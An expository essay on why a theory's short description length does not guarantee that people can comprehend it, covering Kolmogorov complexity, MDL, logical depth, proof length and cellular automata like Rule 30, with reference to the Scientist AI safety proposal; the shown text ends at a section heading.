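# Why a Short Description Is Not Always a Comprehensible One

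## What description length measures and what it means to comprehend a theory

The description length of a theory is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down in a stated language. Statisticians and computer scientists use it to choose between theories that account for the same observations, and they usually treat the shorter theory as the simpler one. But a shorter theory need not be easier to follow. Consider two rules for recolouring a row of cells, each of which takes eight bits to state. Under rule 254, a single black cell spreads into a solid black triangle, which a reader can predict within a minute of seeing the rule. Under rule 30, the centre column of the pattern looks random. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram offered prizes for answers to questions about that column that he had been asking for more than 35 years.

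The distinction between short and comprehensible descriptions matters to anyone who hopes to make an AI system safer by having it state its theories explicitly, as sentences, equations or code, instead of leaving them implicit in a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). People can read an explicit theory, but they may not be able to use it. We need to define description length and comprehension before asking how far a bit count helps to determine whether they can.

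### Counting bits

A string of bits describes something only once sender and receiver have agreed how to decode it, and the most general agreement they can make is to use a programming language. Kolmogorov complexity, an idea that Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each reached independently in the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given object and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it for a reference machine U, a universal computer that can run any program. In symbols:

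$$K(x) = \min\{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and U(p) = x means that U prints x when it runs p. The first million binary digits of π have a very low complexity, because a fixed program computes the digits and specifying where to stop adds only about 30 bits. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program that prints them contains little more than a copy of them. Most strings are like the coin tosses, because there are far fewer short programs than there are longer strings. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

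Changing the programming language changes K by no more than a constant, however large the object is, because a translator lets one language run programs written in another, such as Java programs in LISP. But for small objects that constant can make up most of K. Worse, no program can compute K for every x. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives these two reasons for turning to a more modest approach.

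The modest version is minimum description length, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards. It keeps the idea of counting bits and restricts the language to one in which the shortest description is possible to find. In its basic two-part form it picks, for data D, the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis. In practice, these bits correct the hypothesis's errors.

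Take a string of 10,000 bits that Grünwald uses, the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and suppose that noise has flipped 20 of the bits at scattered places. The pattern itself needs only a program such as `for i = 1 to 2500; print '0001'; next; halt`, which has 43 characters and so, at eight bits a character, 344 bits. The flipped bits still need reporting. Saying that there are 20 of them takes 9 bits in the standard code for whole numbers that Grünwald and Vitányi describe. To say which 20, the sender can number every possible choice of 20 places out of 10,000 and transmit the number of the right one, a device that also appears in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*. The cost is the logarithm of the number of choices:

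$$\log_2 \binom{10000}{20} \approx 204.6$$

That rounds up to 205 bits, and the whole description comes to 344 + 9 + 205 = 558.

| Description of the string | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data, given the hypothesis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied out in full | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| "About a quarter of the bits are 1s" | 18 | about 8,100 | about 8,100 |
| "0001 repeated", with 20 exceptions | 344 | 214 | 558 |

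Sender and receiver agree on the decoding procedures beforehand, so no row includes their length. Knowing the proportion of 1s saves less than a fifth of the length, because it doesn't specify where the 1s fall. The repeating rule saves nearly all of the length, but only when exceptions are rare. If the noise had flipped 5,000 bits, listing them alone would have taken almost 10,000 bits, and a literal copy of the string would have been shorter than the rule plus the list.

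The same sum guards against theories that are too elaborate. For any n points on a graph, a polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through all of them, including their measurement errors. Its L(D|H) is tiny, but its L(H) is large because every coefficient takes bits to write. A straight line has a small L(H) but a large L(D|H). MDL tends to choose a curve between the two, which usually predicts new points better. The method's main weakness is L(H). As Grünwald warns, the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Later versions of MDL avoid this problem for many statistical models by coding the data with a family of hypotheses at once.

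### The simplicity prior

Code lengths turn into probabilities by a short route. Suppose that no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a receiver always knows where each one ends. Then the values of 2 to the power of minus the length, summed over all codewords, come to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), and a set of positive numbers with that property can serve as probabilities. The simplicity prior uses them as starting probabilities for theories:

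$$P(H) \propto 2^{-L(H)}$$

Each bit added to a theory's description halves its prior probability. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the observed data under the theory. With the usual code, L(D|H) equals −log₂ P(D|H), so the product is 2 to the power of −[L(H) + L(D|H)]. The theory with the smallest two-part total is therefore also the most probable given the data.

If two theories fit the data equally well and one is 10 bits shorter, the shorter one gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. Ten bits is little more than one typed character. The longer theory can have equal weight only if it makes the observed data 1,024 times as probable as the shorter one does.

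People who use this arithmetic disagree about what it means. Grünwald and Vitányi call the corresponding distribution over objects, 2 to the power of −K(x), "a rigorous form of Occam's razor", the old advice to prefer simple explanations. In his tutorial, Grünwald denies that MDL depends on believing that simple theories are more likely to be true. He presents the preference for simplicity as a strategy for small samples, and a clever one even when the truth is very complex. For example, a learner who fits polynomials to data from an exponential curve does well to start with low degrees and move up as data accumulate.

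On either reading, the benefit is better prediction of unseen data. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025) connects compression to prediction through prequential coding, in which a learner encodes each new item with a model trained on the earlier ones. A learner that finds a simple model quickly soon predicts well and uses few bits on the rest. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to networks that classify small photographs. They estimated a network's complexity by counting how many more bits this code uses than coding with the fully trained network. On two standard image collections, the estimate had correlations above 0.9 with the error on new images. They also note that researchers still dispute whether Occam-style reasoning holds for networks with enough capacity to memorise their training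 data. This is fairly good evidence that compression is related to prediction by machines. It does not show that a person could understand the model, because no reader is involved and a network that does well on this measure is still a large collection of weights.

### What a reader can do

A theory is comprehensible when a given reader can use it correctly, in the time available, for a stated task. "Correctly" means in line with what the theory implies, so a historian can comprehend the phlogiston theory of burning without believing it. This definition is more practical than asking readers whether they feel they understand, because an examiner can mark their answers. It also has philosophical support from *Understanding as representation manipulability* (Wilkenfeld, 2013), which ties understanding a thing to the ability to manipulate a mental representation of it. *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld,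 2017) adds that accuracy and ability are separate standards, and that understanding improves with either.

Four tasks cover most of what people want from a theory, and the law of falling bodies, h = ½gt², can illustrate all of them.

One purpose is to predict an output. A reader who comprehends the law in this sense can say that a stone dropped from 20 metres lands after about two seconds. A rough answer may be enough. The philosopher Henk de Regt regards good qualitative predictions, made without exact calculation, as a hallmark of understanding.

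Someone who comprehends the law of falling bodies can also say what a change would do. Quadrupling the height doubles the time. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the fall takes nearly two and a half times as long. Someone who had only memorised a table of heights and times could give the time for a listed height, but could not work out the effects of such changes.

A reader may also need to find the part of the theory that bears on a question. This takes no effort with a one-line law, but with a mechanics textbook it can be most of the work. For example, an engineer worried about air resistance wants to find the pages on drag without reading the chapters on orbits. A long theory that allows this is navigable.

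The last task is to say what a term refers to in the world. Someone can put 20 and 9.8 into the formula and get the right number without knowing that t is a time in seconds or that h is a height. The physicist Max Born made this point about Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism in a 1943 lecture. Even if a gifted mathematician had constructed them by pure thought to describe a possible world, Born said, nobody would have had "the slightest idea how to apply them to the real world".

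It makes little sense to call a theory comprehensible without saying for whom and for what, because someone who understands it well enough for one task may not understand it well enough for another. Someone with a doctorate in philosophy understands elementary logic well enough to teach it, but might still look like a beginner beside the logician Alfred Tarski. Understanding how randomly moving molecules produce heat is enough to explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire, but may not be enough for a physicist to derive the properties of a new material. The time available also matters. Equations whose consequences an engineer can work out in an afternoon are comprehensible for designing a plant, but may be useless to an operator who has two minutes to decide whether to shut it down.

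### The view that to understand is to compress

Some thinkers would not separate description length from comprehension. Chaitin, one of the three founders of the theory of program length, holds that "understanding is compression". *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002) treats a scientific theory as a program and the observations as its output. A program as long as its output explains nothing, because every set of observations, however lawless, has a "theory" of that size. Chaitin traces the idea to Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that an extremely complex rule passes for no rule at all. On this view, a worthwhile explanation must be shorter than the observations it explains, and the shorter it is, the better.

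Short descriptions appeal to scientists because physics has advanced by bringing more and more phenomena under a few laws. Einstein described its aim as covering all experience with a minimum of primary concepts, and Chaitin's measure provides a way to quantify that economy. He openly acknowledges that it ignores how long the program takes to run, even if the time is astronomical, and he stresses that simple fundamental laws need not make it quick or easy to deduce how the world behaves. He also wonders whether the emphasis on simplicity reflects the human mind more than the universe.

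Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) argues that one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Wilkenfeld uses the two-part MDL sum to measure shortness. Students who have just crammed for a logic exam may be able to recite more facts than their teacher, including a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher has never memorised. But the teacher can rebuild the derivation from a few basic facts and rules of thumb. One of Wilkenfeld's fellow students memorised an entire proof, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step in the middle. On this account, the teacher has a small "representational kernel" and a process for generating the rest, which the crammer lacks.

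The account explains why recitation is not understanding, and why someone with no detailed knowledge of the oil trade can use a few principles of supply and demand to say what a hurricane on the Gulf Coast will do to prices. It also answers the objection that the world is complicated, so understanding it must be complicated too. A person's understanding has to fit in their head, so it must be simpler than a vastly complicated thing it is about. The statistical case for short descriptions also supports the account, since a person who stores the pattern without the noise will predict better.

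Critics have asked whether compression is needed to explain understanding, or whether useful knowledge would explain it as well. The reply is that understanding has to extend to new cases, and that if the ratio of what a person can produce to what they store matters, so does compression. A harder objection is that some compressions don't help. A run of similar symbols in a proof may allow a shorter encoding, yet someone who remembered that run by a rule and the rest by brute force would understand the proof no better. Wilkenfeld accepts this and counts only compressions that a person could use to reconstruct the information. That is reasonable, but it makes understanding depend partly on the reader's abilities and not only on the length of the text. Two people can have the same short text when only one of them has the process for unpacking it. A later paper, *Compressing Graphs*, amends the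 view differently. It proposes that the content of understanding is a network of connected items that is also compressible, so structure counts as well as length.

The thesis that understanding involves a compressed representation in someone's head therefore doesn't imply that whoever reads a short theory on paper will understand it. That conclusion also requires the premise that readers can unpack the theory for the task at hand.

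### Scientist AI

A prominent proposal in AI safety relies on short, explicit theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, describes Scientist AI, a system designed to explain the world and give probabilities for answers without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model generates theories about what causes what and weighs each one by its fit to the data and by a simplicity prior of the kind described above. Its inference machine, a neural network, then approximates the average of what all the plausible theories predict, so that the system does not rely on a single theory. The intended uses include helping human scientists and blocking dangerous actions by other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues regard it as a core safety requirement that people understand why the system reaches its conclusions, and they want users to be able to question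 any part of an explanation in more depth. They accept that the inference machine's quick answers will often be hard to interpret. They expect the theories to be easier to interpret, because a preference for compact theories that predict well and need little computation "naturally encourages representations that align with human-style explanations".

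## What the mathematics of description length leaves out

Bengio and colleagues expect people to find compact theories easier to interpret. A theory's length in bits cannot by itself settle whether they are right, and some of the reasons have been proved mathematically. The length depends on the language used to write the theory, and it omits the work of deriving the theory's consequences.

### Short in which language?

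Two programming languages agree on Kolmogorov complexity only up to a constant. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, state this result, the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V and every string x:

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c(U,V)$$

Hernández-Orallo notes in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) that the constant c(U, V) is as large as an interpreter that runs one machine's programs on the other. A difference of that size can reverse the ranking of two short theories.

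Suppose a light has two switches, a and b. One theory is that the light is on when at least one switch is up. The other is that it is on when exactly one switch is up, which is how electricians usually wire a staircase. Both theories can be written in either of two small languages. Each language has five symbols, so three bits are enough for a symbol. Both languages include `a` and `b`. Language A also has `and`, `or` and `not`, while language B has `and`, `true` and `xor`, which means "one or the other but not both". Operators come before the things they apply to, so neither language needs brackets.

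| Theory | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one switch is up | `or a b` (9 bits) | `xor xor a b and a b` (21 bits) |
| Exactly one switch is up | `and or a b not and a b` (24 bits) | `xor a b` (9 bits) |

Both languages can express every possible rule for two switches, and these are each language's shortest formulas for the two theories. A learner who applies the simplicity prior in language A gives "at least one" 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight of "exactly one". In language B, the prior favors "exactly one" by a factor of 2¹² = 4,096. Putting both switches up and looking at the light would easily settle the matter here, but when the observations don't distinguish between two theories, the learner's preference between them depends on the choice of language.

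None of this contradicts the invariance theorem. In a full programming language, someone who lacks `xor` can define it once and then use it with a single symbol. The definition would add almost nothing to the length of a theory of a large building with thousands of staircase lights, but it is about as long as a theory of one light. Hernández-Orallo (2014) makes the corresponding point about priors in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*. The theorem makes values of K somewhat stable when they are not very small, but the smallest values carry most of the probability. Choosing a suitable reference machine can bring the prior arbitrarily close to any computable distribution.

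For a human reader, the description language includes everything the reader already knows. An electrician who has a name for the staircase circuit needs only that name. Hernández-Orallo tries to include such knowledge in the measure by using a language model as the reference machine. The complexity of a prompt, in bits, then depends on how improbable the prompt is under the model, given the preceding text. After "1, 3, 5, 7, 9", the model continues with the odd numbers without a further prompt, so the continuation has a complexity of zero. "The kings and queens of England" is also a short description, because the model has memorised the list. A minimal Turing machine would need the names spelled out. A model trained on human writing is probably a better stand-in for a reader than a bare machine, but no actual reader knows everything the model has learned, and a different model would give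 different lengths.

### The time it takes to unpack a theory

Kolmogorov complexity puts no price on running time. Charles Bennett's measure, logical depth, is about nothing else. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, define the depth of a string x, for an allowance of b bits, as the shortest running time of any program that prints x and that nobody could compress by more than b bits:

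$$\text{depth}_b(x) = \min\{\,\text{time}(p) : U(p) = x,\ \ell(p) - K(p) \le b\,\}$$

The allowance rules out programs that are fast only because they contain a needless copy of the output. A million coin tosses are shallow because the shortest program copies them out, which is fast. The repeated block 0001 is shallow too, because its short program finishes quickly.

A list of the results of perfect play from a million full-board chess positions is probably a deep string. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine every result, so a short program could print the list by trying every line of play, though nobody could wait for it to finish. The only known fast programs for printing the exact list have the answers stored in them. A person who has learned the rules has a short and complete theory of the results, but usually cannot tell who wins from a given position.

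Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, combines length and time in one number:

$$Kt(x) = \min\{\,\ell(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here τ(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion) scores 140, as does a 130-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps (about a thousand). Unlike K, Kt is computable. It also has its own invariance theorem, although *Tests of Machine Intelligence* notes that the theorem requires machines that can simulate each other in linear time.

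The logarithm comes from the problem Levin was solving, which was how to search for a program when nothing is known about it. His method runs all programs side by side and halves a program's share of computing time for each extra bit of length. A program of ℓ bits that needs τ steps then finishes after roughly 2^ℓ × τ steps in total, and the logarithm of that product is ℓ + log₂ τ. Kt therefore measures the effort of finding a program and is a poor guide to the effort of using one. A million steps add only about 20 bits to the score, less than three typed characters, but would take a person doing one step a second more than eleven days without a break.

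No general method can calculate, from the length of a theory, an upper limit on how long it will take to work out, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Suppose there were a computable function T such that every n-bit program that ever halts does so within T(n) steps. Someone could then decide whether any n-bit program halts by computing T(n) and running the program for that many steps. If it had not stopped by then, it never would.

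Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can make this decision correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write another program, D, that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H predicts that D halts and halts if H predicts that D runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist, and neither can T. The halting programs of each length have a longest running time, but no procedure can find it, or even an upper limit on it, for every length.

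Reasoning about a program instead of running it doesn't avoid the difficulty. Every program that halts has a proof that it halts, since a complete record of its run is one. Suppose a computable function B(n) gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest such proof for n-bit programs. Then one could mechanically check every proof up to that length. If none showed that the program halts, it would run forever, so this too would solve the halting problem. For any computable limit, therefore, some programs that halt have only longer proofs of halting. The argument needs only a proof system in which no program that runs forever can be proved to halt.

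Antunes and colleagues construct a sequence of strings whose shortest programs have running times that grow faster than any computable function, though more slowly than the busy beaver function, which gives the longest running time of any halting program of a given length. For suitable values of b, allowing programs b + 1 bits longer than the shortest, instead of b, brings the fastest running time down to a computable function. Saving the last bit may therefore make a theory slower to use by an amount that no computable function bounds.

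These theorems describe worst cases, and their strings were constructed for the proof. Nobody has shown that the theories scientists want resemble these strings, and the law of falling bodies, for example, is both short and quick to apply. A prior that also penalises computation, like the one proposed for Scientist AI, would give less weight to slow theories. The theorems show that we cannot use the length of a theory's description to put a limit on the work needed to apply it.

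### What lemmas cost and what they save

If a theory's consequences are slow to derive, its author can derive some of them in advance and add them to the text. These lemmas follow from the axioms, so they don't change what the theory predicts. They make the theory longer but can make its proofs much shorter.

Suppose a theory about a ladder has two axioms: rung 0 is safe, and if a rung is safe, so is the next one. In symbols, these are `S(0)` and `S(x)->S(x+1)`, which total 16 characters. To prove from the axioms alone that rung 1,024 is safe, a reader must apply the second axiom 1,024 times.

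We can shorten the proof by adding a lemma, `S(x)->S(x+2)`, which takes two applications of the axiom to prove. Two applications of that lemma prove `S(x)->S(x+4)`. Each later lemma doubles the jump by applying the previous one twice, so the tenth is `S(x)->S(x+1024)`. Proving the ten lemmas takes 20 steps, and applying the tenth to rung 0 completes the proof in 21 steps instead of 1,024. Once the lemmas are proved, reaching any rung up to 2,047 takes at most 11 steps.

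The ten lemmas add 132 characters, or 1,056 bits at eight bits a character, and make the theory more than nine times as long. A simplicity prior over written theories would divide the weight of the longer, more useful text by 2¹⁰⁵⁶, a number with 318 digits.

A defender of description length could reply that we should count the bits in the proofs as well as those in the theory. The lemmas would then easily save more bits than they add. This is a sensible repair, but it makes the total depend on which questions readers ask. For someone who only wants to know about rung 1, all ten lemmas add bits without shortening any proof they need.

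Logicians call the use of a lemma in a proof a cut. Gerhard Gentzen showed that one can always remove the cuts from a proof in first-order logic, which has variables for objects but not for properties of objects. Every formula in the resulting proof is part of some formula in the final statement. *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* describes how much longer such a proof can be, even though it contains no outside ideas and so might seem easier to follow. Even in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", some statements have cut-free proofs that are exponentially longer than their proofs with cuts. With variables and the words "all" and "some", the growth can exceed any fixed number of nested exponentials.

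Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov found sequences of theorems that show this growth, which *Proof Theory of Quantifier Shifts* (2026) uses as its worst cases. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) puts the gap in terms of a tower of 2s. There are proofs with lemmas of length n whose theorems have only lemma-free proofs of length 2ₙ, where

$$2_0 = 1, \qquad 2_{n+1} = 2^{2_n}$$

The tower begins 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536. The next number has 19,729 digits.

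George Boolos gave an example that is easier to picture in "A Curious Inference" (1987). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, set it out in full. It has the two ladder axioms, now for a property D and starting from 1, and three more that define a function f:

$$f(x,1)=2, \qquad f(1,y+1)=f(1,y)+2, \qquad f(x+1,y+1)=f(x,f(x+1,y))$$

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. Here f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2 to the power of y, and f(3, y) is an exponential tower of y 2s. Both f(4, 4) and f(5, 3) equal a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is two steps further on in the recursion. The five axioms fit on a few lines, but a proof without cuts has to reach f(5, 5) more or less one number at a time, and the universe has too few atoms to write such a proof down.

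Boolos also gave a short proof, in a logic that allows statements about properties as well as objects. Call a number reachable if it belongs to every set that contains 1 and the successor of each of its members. If y is reachable, so is f(1, y). And if f(x, y) is reachable for every reachable y, so is f(x + 1, y). Applying this second step four times, starting from f(1, y), shows that f(5, y) is reachable for every reachable y. Since 5 is reachable, f(5, 5) is too. The numbers with property D form one of the sets in the definition, so f(5, 5) has property D.

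This proof is short because of its definitions and lemmas, and also because of the more expressive logic. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) separates the theorem about the length of cut-free proofs from the one about expressiveness. Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated provers, which could not solve it without help. The provers were then given two definitions, one for sets of the required kind and one for reachable values of f. Neither definition adds a fact about f or D, but with them the provers found the lemmas on their own and produced a short proof.

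Ordinary mathematics is less extreme. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured formal proofs in mathlib, the main library for the proof-checking language Lean, and in 96 projects of AI-written mathematics from OpenAI. In mathlib, 13% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 40% of OpenAI's proofs. Mathlib's proofs also achieved 73% of the shortening available from proving each repeated piece once and reusing it, while OpenAI's achieved 31%. Lemmas thus usually save space in mathlib, even within a single proof. Aryal finds that many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs are unnecessary, but a claim that makes a proof longer may still show a reader where the argument is going, and counting symbols cannot distinguish helpful claims from useless ones.

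### Attempts to measure usable structure

Some researchers have tried to separate the part of a description that a learner could use from the part that merely records accidents. Moshe Koppel's notion of sophistication, from 1988, does this for a single string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a simple version:

$$\text{nsoph}_c(x) = \min_S\{\,K(S) : K(x \mid S) > \log_2|S| - c\,\}$$

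The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest description of a set S in which x is a typical member. Typical means that the shortest way to pick out x from S is to give its place in a list of the set. For the noisy string in which 20 errors interrupt the repeating block 0001, a suitable S contains every string with exactly 20 such errors. The description of S includes the repeating rule but not the 205 bits that locate the errors. A million coin tosses have almost no sophistication, because they are typical of the set of all strings of their length, which has a very short description.

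Sophistication captures the difference between pattern and noise better than K does, but as a measure of the difficulty a reader faces, it also ignores computing time. The mixing of two fluids looks intricate, but its sophistication may be low because a short program with unlimited computing time could reproduce it from suitable initial data. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* links highly sophisticated strings to strings of enormous depth through the busy beaver function. No one can point to an example of a highly sophisticated string. Chaitin proved that each formal system has a limit L such that the system contains no proof that any particular string has K greater than L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand, and that the same limit applies to sophistication.

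In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado proposed a definition of comprehension that requires a dominant pattern explaining every symbol in the evidence, without exceptions. By that definition, describing the noisy string in 558 bits instead of 10,000 is good compression but not comprehension, because the description only lists the 20 errors. They called a string k-incomprehensible, with a high k, when a good explanation of it is hard to learn, and they distinguished this from being compressible and from being slow to compute. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they wrote that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information but "not the complexity to understand them".

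The definition led to an intelligence test, the C-test, made of letter series graded by Kt. One series at difficulty 9 is a, d, g, j, and the next letter is m. One at difficulty 12 is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the next letter is g, because the letters in odd places run backwards through the alphabet while those in even places move forwards two letters at a time. The test excluded series with two equally simple continuations. For example, the series a, b, b, c, c could continue with c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice.

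The C-test is the closest of these measures to a human reader because people have taken it. Hernández-Orallo reports preliminary results in which their scores correlated with the difficulty of the series and with their results on an IQ test. But these people had to find the rule themselves. Someone who is told the rule for the second series can continue it in seconds. A reader of an explicit theory has also been given the rule and must then apply it, which a short series of letters barely tests.

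Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues introduce, starts from an observer with limited computing power. It uses the two-part sum from minimum description length but admits only programs that finish within a time limit T. For random data X, the best such program is

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}$$

Here 𝒫_T is the set of programs that can both generate data and assign probabilities to them within the limit. The length of P\* in bits is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is their time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer. Suppose a good pseudorandom generator stretches a 1,000-bit secret key into a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is little more than 1,000 bits. But to any observer without the key and with realistic computing time, the output has almost a million bits of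 randomness and almost no structure.

A limited observer may also need a theory longer than the program that generated the data. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the culprit has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a mathematical version of this situation. They generated sequences from a table of transition probabilities between eight symbols and gave a network only part of the table. The network learned to use that part and infer the rest from the sequence, although the generating program contained no method of inference. The estimated epiplexity was higher than when the network had the whole table.

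In another experiment, networks had to predict the state of a cellular automaton many steps ahead. With enough computing power, the best network apparently found the short solution of working through the steps one by one. The best networks with less computing power had longer descriptions and probably relied on recognising recurring patterns and how they collide. If people are like these weaker networks in this respect, a theory that suits them may have to be longer than the shortest correct one.

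Epiplexity does not measure how well a person would understand a theory. The observers in the experiments are neural networks, and Finzi and colleagues estimate the length of a program from how a network's errors fall during training. A program that is optimal within a time limit may be unreadable. The researchers also stress that their measure counts structure of every kind, whether or not it helps with a given task. In principle, one could replace the time limit with a limit on memory, a restricted class of programs, or a sufficiently good description of human memory and knowledge, but nobody has such a description.

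Without a model of a person, the mathematics cannot show how often readers fail to understand a short theory, or how many lemmas are too many for someone who has to find the right one. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) argues from work on perception, learning and reasoning that formal complexity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn and process. A measure of complexity depends on assumptions about which representations the learner already has, much as the length of the staircase theory depends on having a word for `xor`. Those assumptions can only come from evidence about people.

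The calculations also leave out what a theory's terms refer to. If `S` in the ladder theory meant "sold" instead of "safe", the axioms would still take 16 characters and the proof would still take 21 steps.

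## Short rules that resist understanding: cellular automata, small Turing machines and a one-line axiom

Mathematicians built the strings in the theorems about running time to be difficult. Small programs that nobody designed to be difficult are a clearer test, because we can fix the length of a rule and see how much a reader can do with it.

### Two rules of eight bits

An elementary cellular automaton consists of a row of cells, each live (1) or dead (0), and a rule for producing the next row. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of states, so a rule is a list of eight bits, each giving the next state for one combination. There are 2⁸ = 256 such lists, and a rule's number is its list read as a binary number.

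| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 90 amounts to "left XOR right": a cell becomes live when exactly one of its neighbours is live. Rule 30 is "left XOR (centre OR right)". Starting from a single live cell, they produce these rows:

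```
Row     Rule 90        Rule 30
0          1              1
1         101            111
2        10001          11001
3       1010101        1101111
4      100000001      110010001
5     10100000101    11011110111
```

Under Rule 30, the middle cell of row 4 depends on the three cells above it, which are 0, 1 and 1. "Centre OR right" gives 1, the left cell is 0, and 0 XOR 1 is 1. Anyone can learn to do this in a minute, and it is no harder in row 4,000 than in row 4.

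Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each live cell in effect sends one copy of itself down to the left and one down to the right, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel. The number of copies that would reach a cell without any cancelling is the number of downward paths to it from the starting cell, which is an entry in Pascal's triangle. The cell is live when that number is odd. For the cell x places to the right of the centre in row t,

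$$\text{state}(t,x) = \binom{t}{(t+x)/2} \bmod 2$$

and the cell is dead when t + x is odd. Nobody needs to calculate the binomial coefficient itself. It is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of the lower number lines up with a 1 in the upper number. For the cell 40 places to the right in row 1,000, the lower number is 520. In binary, 1,000 is 1111101000 and 520 is 1000001000, so the cell is live. Two places further on, the lower number is 521, which ends in a 1 where 1,000 has a 0, so that cell is dead.

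Rule 30 has no known shortcut of this kind. Working out the middle cell of row 1,000 means filling in about 500,000 cells. At one cell a second, that would take a person nearly six days without sleep. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) compares Rule 30 with Rule 90, starting from a row with a live cell on each side of a dead centre. Under Rule 90, the contributions from the two sides cancel, and the centre stays dead forever. Under Rule 30, the cancellation soon fails and the centre comes alive, because OR gives 1 when both of its inputs are 1.

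Rule 30's formula has one more operation than Rule 90's, but that alone does not explain why its pattern is harder to predict. Rule 254's formula, "left OR (centre OR right)", is as long as Rule 30's, yet it fills in a solid triangle, the easiest of the three patterns to predict.

### How much is known about Rule 30

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible when no method can predict what it will do much faster than running it. Rule 30 is the standard candidate. Wolfram offered prizes for answering three questions about its centre column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether live and dead cells are equally common in it in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell takes at least n steps of work. Proving that it does take at least n steps would establish one form of irreducibility. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from an independent research project, still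 listed all three questions as open in October 2026.

Erica Jen showed that at most one column can ever start to repeat. Condrey later proved that no column ever becomes constant if the starting row is finite and has at least one live cell, but the proof does not rule out a column that eventually alternates between live and dead or repeats a longer cycle. Rowland's *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2006) explains the nested pattern near the right-hand edge, but the centre column gets further from that edge with every row.

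Another result rules out some simple shortcuts. One kind of shortcut would be a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of a row number, lowest first, and then outputs the centre cell of that row. Rule 90's centre cell is live in row 0 and dead in every later row, so two states are enough, one for "only zeros so far" and one for "there has been a 1". For Rule 30, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that such a machine would need at least 8,191 states, if one exists.

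Readers of Rule 30 know what its terms refer to and can quickly find the relevant entry in the list of eight. They cannot predict a distant cell, and usually they cannot say what a change would do either. One exception is that flipping a cell always flips the cell below and to the right of it, provided nothing further right has changed, because "left" enters the rule through XOR alone. Flipping the starting cell 1,000 places to the left of the centre is therefore certain to flip the centre cell of row 1,000, and a reader can be sure of this without knowing whether that centre cell was live before the change.

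Some less detailed questions about Rule 30 also have answers. MathWorld notes that the number of live cells in row n is very close to n. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if the starting cells are chosen by coin tosses, the centre cell of every later row is live with probability exactly one half. The proof does not carry over to the pattern that grows from one cell.

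Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible, and people may have failed to find a shortcut only because of how they searched. If someone finds one, the rule will become much easier to comprehend, though its description will still be the same eight bits.

### Rule 110, and the option of predicting less

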